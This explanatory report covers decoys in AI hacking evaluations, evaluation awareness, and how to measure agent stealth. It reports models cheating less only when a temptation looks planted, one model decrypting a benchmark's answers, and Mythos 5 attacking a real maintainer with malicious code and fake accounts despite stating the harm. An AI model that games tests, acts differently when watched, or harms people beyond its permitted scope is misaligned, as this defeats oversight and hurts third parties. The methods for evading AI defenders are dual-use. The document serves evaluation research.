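"Honeypot" has another meaning in alignment testing, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend and respects the limits they set. There, a honeypot is a tempting chance to misbehave, such as a shortcut that would earn a high score without doing the task. Evaluators use it to catch the model itself rather than an intruder, and it needs no network or alarm.

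A model can recognize this kind of honeypot too. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two Claude models on a task with a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it).

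Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10 percent of runs across a set of such honeypots, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws, it exploited them. This suggests that the model avoided temptations that looked planted but was no more honest otherwise. The evidence is thin because the comparison rests on one ordinary task, and peralice, who spent a couple of days on the work, calls the results "very tentative".

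A planted password can be a honeypot in both senses. Suppose evaluators tell an agent to attack a network but leave one server alone, and then plant a password for that server. An agent that uses the password has set off a decoy and also broken a rule. If the instructions allow attacks on every machine, using the password may be careless, but it is not misconduct. Reports on AI agents and honeypots can be confusing if they don't make clear whether the evaluators measured setting off decoys or breaking rules.

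### How one suspicion leads to the other

Crude decoys can make an agent suspect a test. Suppose the agent starts by giving a 20 percent chance to the network being a test, and expects an obviously fake password file in half of all tests but in only 5 percent of real networks. These numbers are invented. After finding such a file, the agent should put the chance of a test at 71 percent:

P(test | fake file) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

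If the agent expected to find such files as often in real networks as in test networks, its estimate of the chance that it is in a test would stay at 20 percent. Many companies plant decoys in their real networks, so an agent that knows this should be slower to conclude that it is in a test.

An agent that suspects a test should also judge each machine differently. It may expect more decoys, because evaluators can plant as many as they like. But signs of disuse, such as empty mailboxes and files that all date from the same afternoon, no longer help it identify decoys, because the genuine machines in a test network show them too.

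In the earlier example of a network with 5 decoys among 100 machines, a certain clue raised the chance that a machine was a decoy to 30 percent, because only 10 percent of genuine machines showed it. In a test network, 80 percent of the genuine machines might show the clue, the same share as among the decoys:

P(decoy | clue) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.05

A clue can give an agent good evidence that somebody built the network recently, but no evidence about which machines are fake. The chance that any particular machine is fake is then the same as before the agent saw the clue.

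It can therefore be hard to tell from an agent's reasoning what it noticed. If the agent writes that a mail server "looks staged" because nobody has ever sent a message from it, evaluators could count this as recognizing a decoy or as evaluation awareness. They can check whether the agent also called the genuine servers staged. If it did, it probably noticed how the evaluators had built the network. In simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues similarly could not always tell whether a model thought that a website was fake or that its own tools were returning invented results.

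### What a sandboxed agent found out

Some clues that an agent is being tested have nothing to do with decoys. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from April 2026, describes an experiment in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to find out how and why it was there. At first, the agent could reach language models through an internal relay but had no access to outside networks.

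The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and in security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username, and recognized the cloud provider from details of the hardware and software. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained for its research, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate history of AISI's research themes. After each round, AISI tried to hide what the agent had found, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover it. The agent concluded from this evidence and what it knew about AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

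More realistic decoys would not have hidden any of these clues. Removing every identifying detail may not help either, because an empty environment can suggest a test, as AISI points out. Evaluators would have to replace the details with plausible ones, much as the owner of a honeypot has to fake signs of use.

AISI asked OpenClaw to look for these clues, so the experiment shows what an agent can find, not what it would normally notice. But an agent attacking a network does some of the same searching, since it reads settings and looks up machine names to find its way around.

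### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness was rare in early 2025. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls that the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in "maybe 1 or 2%" of cases. Hobbhahn also describes a later jump from 2% to 20.6%.

Other researchers asked models directly whether a conversation was a test. The news site The Decoder reported on an early study of this kind by Needham and colleagues. Most models overestimated how accurate their answers were, and newer models were no better.

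*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

Some models can even identify which test they are taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. Recognizing the test helped the model cheat in these cases, so such awareness does not always make a model more cautious.

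Ivanov quotes a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, describing an experiment by Anthropic's researchers. They weakened a signal inside a Claude model that was associated with being in a test. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Weakening other signals had much smaller effects. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation would be that awareness of a test can improve a model's behavior in it.

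A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does, so counts of test awareness based on written reasoning can be too low. A table by Failure First gives a rate, taken from Anthropic's system card, of about 29 percent for such unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, meaning whether test results hold outside the test. OpenAI also monitors models during training and in use, and has auditors look for misbehavior. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company believes newer models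 can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. The summary advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test, just as they can reveal a honeypot.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, also from December 2026, reports the highest figure. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, however, and the figure comes from tests of conduct, not networks with decoys. It also can't be compared directly with Hobbhahn's 1 or 2 percent, because the models faced different tests.

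Models also sometimes suspect a test in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, in which the model reasoned about a simulation at a rate of 0.76 percent in the company's internal use. This false-alarm rate is low, but it comes mostly from everyday work. A hacking exercise with access to the real internet is harder to interpret, because part of what the agent sees is simulated and part is real.

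### A real project that looked like a lure

AISI's July 2026 test was such an exercise. Agents with internet access had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against real people or organizations in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

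The agent seems to have believed both that it was using a real website and that it was in a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers it found there as part of the test. In its first report on the incident, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent thought it was in a test.

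Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI later replayed the situation to see whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns. Another program generated fake results for its commands, so the replays could not harm anyone. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model what it thought of the attack.

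With about four clarifications that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

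These findings resemble the gap between recognition and action in the Honeyquest questionnaire. But a model lost nothing by attacking a trap in that questionnaire, whereas here the model itself had described the harm.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated are also relevant to decoys. The researchers compiled a list of invalid reasons and counted how often they appeared in its answers:

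| Reason for calling the maintainer simulated | Share of answers | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many developers use AI assistants |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Developers often mention them in public |
| The profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | Open projects commonly do |
| Hardly anyone has downloaded the software | 43% | Most small projects have few users |
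| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

An agent that looks for decoys could make the same mistakes. The small number of downloads resembles the lack of use seen in decoys, and the invitation to contribute looks like bait. The date also misled Qwen in the experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues. In a few answers, Mythos 5 even treated independent websites' agreement on the date as a sign of a very good simulation. An agent that reasons this way will find evidence of a fake in anything, because it counts both contradictions and their absence as evidence.

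All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was motivated reasoning, meaning that Mythos 5's goal of completing the task influenced its conclusion. If they are right, the belief that the target was simulated justified the attack more than it caused it.

Anthropic came to a similar view in September 2026, after studying other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic had said the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

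Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

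Other models in those incidents reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when reruns included clues that the attack was unauthorized. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it went on attacking, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

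An agent's remark that a password is a decoy, or part of a test, therefore calls for the same caution. The agent may have decided to use the password before making the remark. To find out whether the belief affects the agent's actions, evaluators have to change the evidence and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, a model's belief that its surroundings are not real, from the belief that its alignment is being tested. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely and so look worse in a test than it is in real use, while one that thinks its alignment is being tested may hold back and look better.

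They measured both in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a third party that the agent should have left alone. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and how often they stated in their reasoning that the results of their commands were fabricated, as they in fact were:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
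|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret because the model nearly always recognized the simulation. It might behave better on the real internet, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked most often and seldom stated that the results were fabricated, so simulation awareness is a less convincing excuse for its attacks.

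In its reasoning, Mythos 5 also raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are better behaved or just better at recognizing this kind of test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned alignment, so a model's measured awareness can depend heavily on whether researchers read its reasoning or ask it directly.

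### Decoy realism and evaluation awareness

None of these studies of evaluation awareness varied how realistic the decoys were. The experiments with realistic decoys, such as Honeyval, AgentSnare and WebMaze, did not measure whether agents thought they were in a test. It is therefore unknown whether more realistic decoys would reduce evaluation awareness, or by how much.

An experiment could vary the decoys and the network separately. Some agents would attack a sparse, newly built network, and others would attack one with years of plausible mail and logs. In each network, half the agents would find crude decoys and half would find realistic ones. Afterward, the evaluators would ask the agents to pick out the fakes from a set of assets that included genuine ones, and then ask what the exercise was for. Because asking about fakes suggests a purpose, a separate group of agents should get the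 question about purpose first.

If agents in the lived-in network suspected a test more often when the decoys were crude, the decoys would be revealing the test. If their suspicion depended only on the network, better decoys would not make the test more convincing. The evaluators would also have to check whether agents that suspected a test treated the decoys differently, since the replays with Mythos 5 show that a model can change its answer without changing what it does.

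## What does the number of decoys set off say about an agent's stealth?

The number of decoys an agent sets off is weak evidence of its stealth (its ability to reach a goal without alerting the defenders). The count also depends on where the decoys were, whether the agent recognized them, and whether it had any reason to avoid them. Two agents can set off almost the same number of decoys even though one would set off almost none if it acted on its suspicions, while the other's count would hardly change.

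Decoys are also only one kind of alarm. In two studies with AI defenders, the attacking agents had instructions to be stealthy, but they did so much network scanning and password guessing that the defenders often noticed them in under an hour.

### Four probabilities in one number

Adding recognition to the earlier formula for the chance of an alert gives

trip rate = e × [r × a + (1 − r) × u]

- e is the chance that the agent meets the decoy.
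- r is the chance that it recognizes a decoy it has met, before touching it.
- a is the chance that it touches a decoy it has recognized.
- u is the chance that it touches a decoy it has not recognized.

The formula assumes that every touch raises an alert. In the earlier calculation about crude and faithful decoys, a stood for the chance of leaving a recognized decoy alone, and u was 1.

Two results from Horizon3.ai's written test illustrate the formula. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning and took the bait 73 percent of the time. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 10 and 68 percent. Every model saw every text, so e is 1:

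Opus 4.8: 0.98a + 0.02u = 0.73

Maverick: 0.10a + 0.90u = 0.68

If each model stopped touching the decoys it recognized (a = 0) and otherwise behaved as before, Opus 4.8 would take the bait at most 2 percent of the time. Maverick would still take it 58 to 68 percent of the time, because recognized decoys account for at most 10 percentage points of its 68 percent trip rate. Opus 4.8 has the higher trip rate, but it could set off far fewer decoys without getting better at recognizing them.

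This is only an illustration, because the published shares may have different denominators. The 98 percent might include texts without bait, for example, or answers in which the model suspected one line and attacked another.

The calculation also doesn't account for the genuine assets an agent would avoid out of caution. If Opus 4.8 suspects nearly all of those too, acting on its suspicions would make it hard to detect but useless as an attacker, much like GPT-4o after the warning from Ayzenshteyn and colleagues.

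The rate at which an agent sets off decoys describes how it behaves under one set of instructions. Real attackers can tell an agent to avoid suspected decoys. Evaluators who want to know how stealthy an agent can be have to give it a reason to avoid detection.

### Per decoy or per run

A trip rate can be a share of decoys or a share of runs, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an agent touches each decoy with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance that a run with n decoys raises at least one alert is

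1 − 0.9^n

If an agent has an independent 10 percent chance of setting off each decoy, it will set off at least one in 27 percent of runs with three decoys and 65 percent of runs with ten. An agent will therefore look less stealthy in a network with more decoys, even if it behaves the same way.

The share of runs with at least one alert is closer to what matters to a defender, since a single alert can be enough to start an investigation. But a run without an alert shows stealth only if the agent also achieved something. A useful measure would be the share of runs in which the agent reached its objective before setting off any alert. In Tracebit's test with ARTEX, the agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs but touched a canary in all 59, so no run succeeded without an alert.

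The order of events matters too. If the only alert comes after the agent has copied the database, the log still shows a tripped decoy, but the defender learns of the theft too late to stop it.

### Errors in both directions

Some features of a test make agents look less stealthy than they would be in a real attack, and others make them look more stealthy:

| Feature of the test | Effect on decoys set off | How stealthy the agent looks |
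|---|---|---|
| An alert costs the agent nothing | More | Less than it could be |
| The agent takes planted assets for clues in an exercise | More | Less than it could be |
| The decoys are crude and the agent avoids what it recognizes | Fewer | More than it is |
| The agent thinks the evaluators are judging its conduct | Fewer | More than it is |
| The decoys are far from any route to the target | Fewer | More than it is |
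| The agent is too weak to reach the decoys | None | The test gives no evidence |

A belief that the network is a test appears twice because its effect depends on what the agent thinks the test is for.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The following numbers are invented, and the agent meets every decoy:

| Situation | r | a | u | Trip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network with realistic decoys | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 58% |
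| Test with crude decoys and no penalty | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 62% |
| The same test with a penalty | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 14% |

The test without a penalty gives an almost accurate result only because the missing penalty offsets how easy the crude decoys are to recognize. If the evaluators add a penalty but keep those decoys, the result becomes much less accurate.

Who should worry about a test's error also depends on whether it understates or overstates an agent's stealth. Anyone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should worry most about tests that make it look clumsier than it is, as should a company that wants to know whether its own decoys would catch an intruder. A penetration tester choosing a quiet agent should worry more about crude decoys, because an agent that avoids those may still set off better ones.

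### Networks where nobody is watching

Most range results concern how far an agent gets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its two ranges at the time, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, as "small, undefended enterprise networks" in which the attacker already has a foothold. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI did not penalize actions that would trigger alerts, so these completion rates don't measure stealth.

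AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route through it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The number of successful attacks on a harder network does not show whether a defender would have noticed them.

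AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* did include real monitoring. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, models attacked a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in model fees.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. AISI mentions no decoys and no instruction to stay hidden, so the basic system's lack of alerts is not evidence that the agent was trying to avoid detection.

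The two systems monitored the same exercise and produced different results, which shows that stealth depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Decoy alarms can be identical for every agent, so an evaluator can compare two agents without asking whether the monitoring was better for one of them.

### Agents with instructions to hide

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to two test networks, one modeled on a company and the other on a military intelligence scenario. The attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and were instructed to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and hide their traces. The defender had full documentation of the network, started 30 minutes before the attacker and could respond to an alert by blocking the attacker's address.

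The defender ran either on Opus 4.6 or on alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. There was one run for each combination:

| Network | Defender's model | First detection after | Machines the attacker took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 |
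| Military | alias2-mini | Never | 0 of 15 |

In the last row, the attacker noisily made thousands of login attempts, but the defender missed them because it was monitoring a different part of the network. An evaluator who looked only at detection would consider this the stealthiest of the four attacks.

Early detection also did not ensure a good defense. In the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker much sooner than Opus 4.6, but it left default passwords unchanged and later locked itself out of its own machine.

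Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were noisy despite the instructions and conclude that the study probably overestimates how well defenders detect attackers. They leave open whether instructions alone can make an agent stealthy. Defenders could set up decoy services, but the paper's breakdown of their responses lists none.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 further experiments on the same two networks. In each, the attacker imitated one of five state-backed hacking groups. The attacker's general instructions ranked stealthy methods ahead of noisy ones. The profile for APT29, a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence, also called for "ultra-stealth" in operations lasting months or years. The profile for APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, was more aggressive.

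The defenders noticed the attacker in 13 of the 20 experiments, after between 8 minutes and about 2 hours. They never noticed it in four, although the paper's text counts only three, and the remaining three experiments gave no detection time. The two Russian profiles allow a rough check on whether the call for stealth made a difference:

| Network and defender | Aggressive profile (APT28) | Stealthy profile (APT29) |
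|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 30 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Company, alias2-mini | 8 min | 35 min |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 90 min | 35 min |
| Military, alias2-mini | No detection time | 16 min |

The stealthy profile went unnoticed for longer in the company network, but for less time in the one comparable military experiment. Each condition was run only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

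Short time limits also make agents look less stealthy than they could be. The attacker in this experiment had about five and a half hours, so it could not spread its work over months. It started without a map of the network, and the obvious ways to begin are scanning and password guessing, the two activities that most often gave it away. An agent with a stolen password and several weeks might be much harder to notice.

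Balassone and colleagues report no traditional evasion, such as disguising traffic or removing traces, although their list of techniques includes encoded commands and sabotage of security software in a few experiments. They did observe another form of stealth. In 8 of the 10 experiments in the company network, the attacking agent took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing machines, through a login that nobody had changed. The agent's commands then looked like ordinary administration. In one experiment, the agent gained control of the whole network in 84 minutes without the defender noticing.

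The agents may have chosen Velociraptor because it was powerful and easy to enter, not because it was quiet. The effect on the defender is the same either way, but the reason matters to an evaluator, because an agent that was quiet by luck may set off more decoys in a network where Velociraptor has a better password.

Neither study measured stealth by counting the decoys an agent set off. A decoy could have added useful evidence, since a planted password raises an alert even if the agent found it through a trusted tool. It would also have given both defenders the same alert, even though one was monitoring the wrong part of the network.

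### Measuring each part separately

Evaluators can get only the trip rate from the alarm log. To estimate the four probabilities that determine it, they have to record other events and vary the conditions.

The chance of meeting a decoy (e) is the easiest to measure. Evaluators can search the output of the agent's commands for the decoy's name, address or contents. If none of these appears during the run, the agent never met the decoy, and the run should not count when measuring recognition.

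Recognition (r) is harder to measure because agents do not always write down their suspicions. Evaluators can read the agent's reasoning up to the moment it touches the decoy, and they can ask questions after the run. But after the run, the agent may have learned from touching the decoy, and a question about decoys suggests that there were some. A better method would be to copy the agent's state when the decoy comes into view and ask the copy how likely each of several assets is to be fake. The original agent would continue without seeing the question. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly used separate runs to ask Mythos 5 about its attack.

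Some of those assets should be genuine look-alikes. If evaluators repeated the imagined run many times, the administrator's notes could contain the planted login in half of the runs and a working login for a real backup machine in the other half, with the same name in the same place. Let f be the false-alarm rate for the genuine logins. If its actions depend only on what it believes, it will use decoys at the rate d and genuine logins at the rate g:

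d = r × a + (1 − r) × u

g = f × a + (1 − f) × u

Subtracting one from the other gives

g − d = (r − f) × (u − a)

The factor r − f measures how well the agent tells decoys from genuine logins, and u − a measures how much its belief changes what it does. If either factor is zero, the agent uses decoys and genuine logins equally often. For example, an agent with r = 0.6, f = 0.1, u = 0.9 and a = 0.3 would use 84 percent of the genuine logins and 54 percent of the decoys. The difference of 30 percentage points is the product of the two factors, 0.5 × 0.6.

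With look-alikes alone, a small difference could mean either that the agent cannot recognize decoys or that it recognizes them and uses them anyway. The answers from the copies give r and f, and the rest of the formula then shows whether the agent acts on those answers.

### Warnings, penalties and controls

Evaluators can then run the same agent under different conditions:

| What they vary | What the comparison can show |
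|---|---|
| Decoys or none | How much decoys slow the agent down or distract it |
| Warning or none | Whether the agent can recognize decoys when it expects them, and how many genuine assets it gives up |
| Penalty for alerts or none | Whether the agent touches recognized decoys because doing so costs nothing |

Combining all three gives eight groups of runs. The groups without decoys are necessary because a warning may slow an agent down even when there are no decoys to find. If the trip rate falls after a penalty is added while recognition stays the same, the agent had probably been taking risks because tripping a decoy carried no penalty. If the agent's use of genuine look-alikes falls by just as much, the penalty has only made it more cautious in general.

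The penalty has to have consequences for the agent during the exercise. Stating it in the instructions may be enough to change a model's answer on a questionnaire, but in a network the evaluators can also enforce it, for example by closing the account the agent is using. Telling every agent the same rules in advance would keep the exercise from becoming a test of how quickly an agent discovers the penalty.

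Tracebit's test range, the Deception Factory, shows how evaluators can keep such comparisons fair. It can run 120 copies of a simulated company's cloud environment at once. The researchers first run an attack without the new trap, then repeat it with the trap, keeping the model, provider, instructions and time limit the same. Without any deception, agents take about 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise the most complex environment.

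The company learned some of its precautions from failures. Agents found access that earlier agents had left behind, so each run now starts in a fresh copy of the network. Leftover access could distort the count of decoys set off, because an agent that uses it may skip the route where the decoys are. Agents also completed attacks that the scoring software did not detect. Reading the transcripts is useful because an evaluator who relied on such software would mistake a successful, quiet attack for a failed one.

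Tracebit runs each technique ten times on every model. Its score depends on the objectives an agent reaches, which suits a company that wants to know whether a trap stops attacks. For measuring trip rates, ten runs are few. If an agent touches a decoy in 26 percent of runs, there is still about a 5 percent chance that ten runs will pass without a touch:

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

Evaluators would need about 80 runs on each side of the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between trip rates of 80 and 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four of the eight groups contain decoys, and two of those four have a penalty. Forty runs in each of the four would therefore be enough to test the penalty, provided that it has about the same effect with and without a warning.

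How often an agent sets off decoys is hard to judge without a comparison, so human testers should attack the same network under the same rules. In the Tularosa study, 22 of 30 professionals who faced decoys without a warning tried to log in to at least one. An agent with a similar rate might be no less stealthy than a professional. But half the machines in that network were decoys, so the professionals' rate would be a poor standard for an agent in a network where only one machine in twenty is fake.
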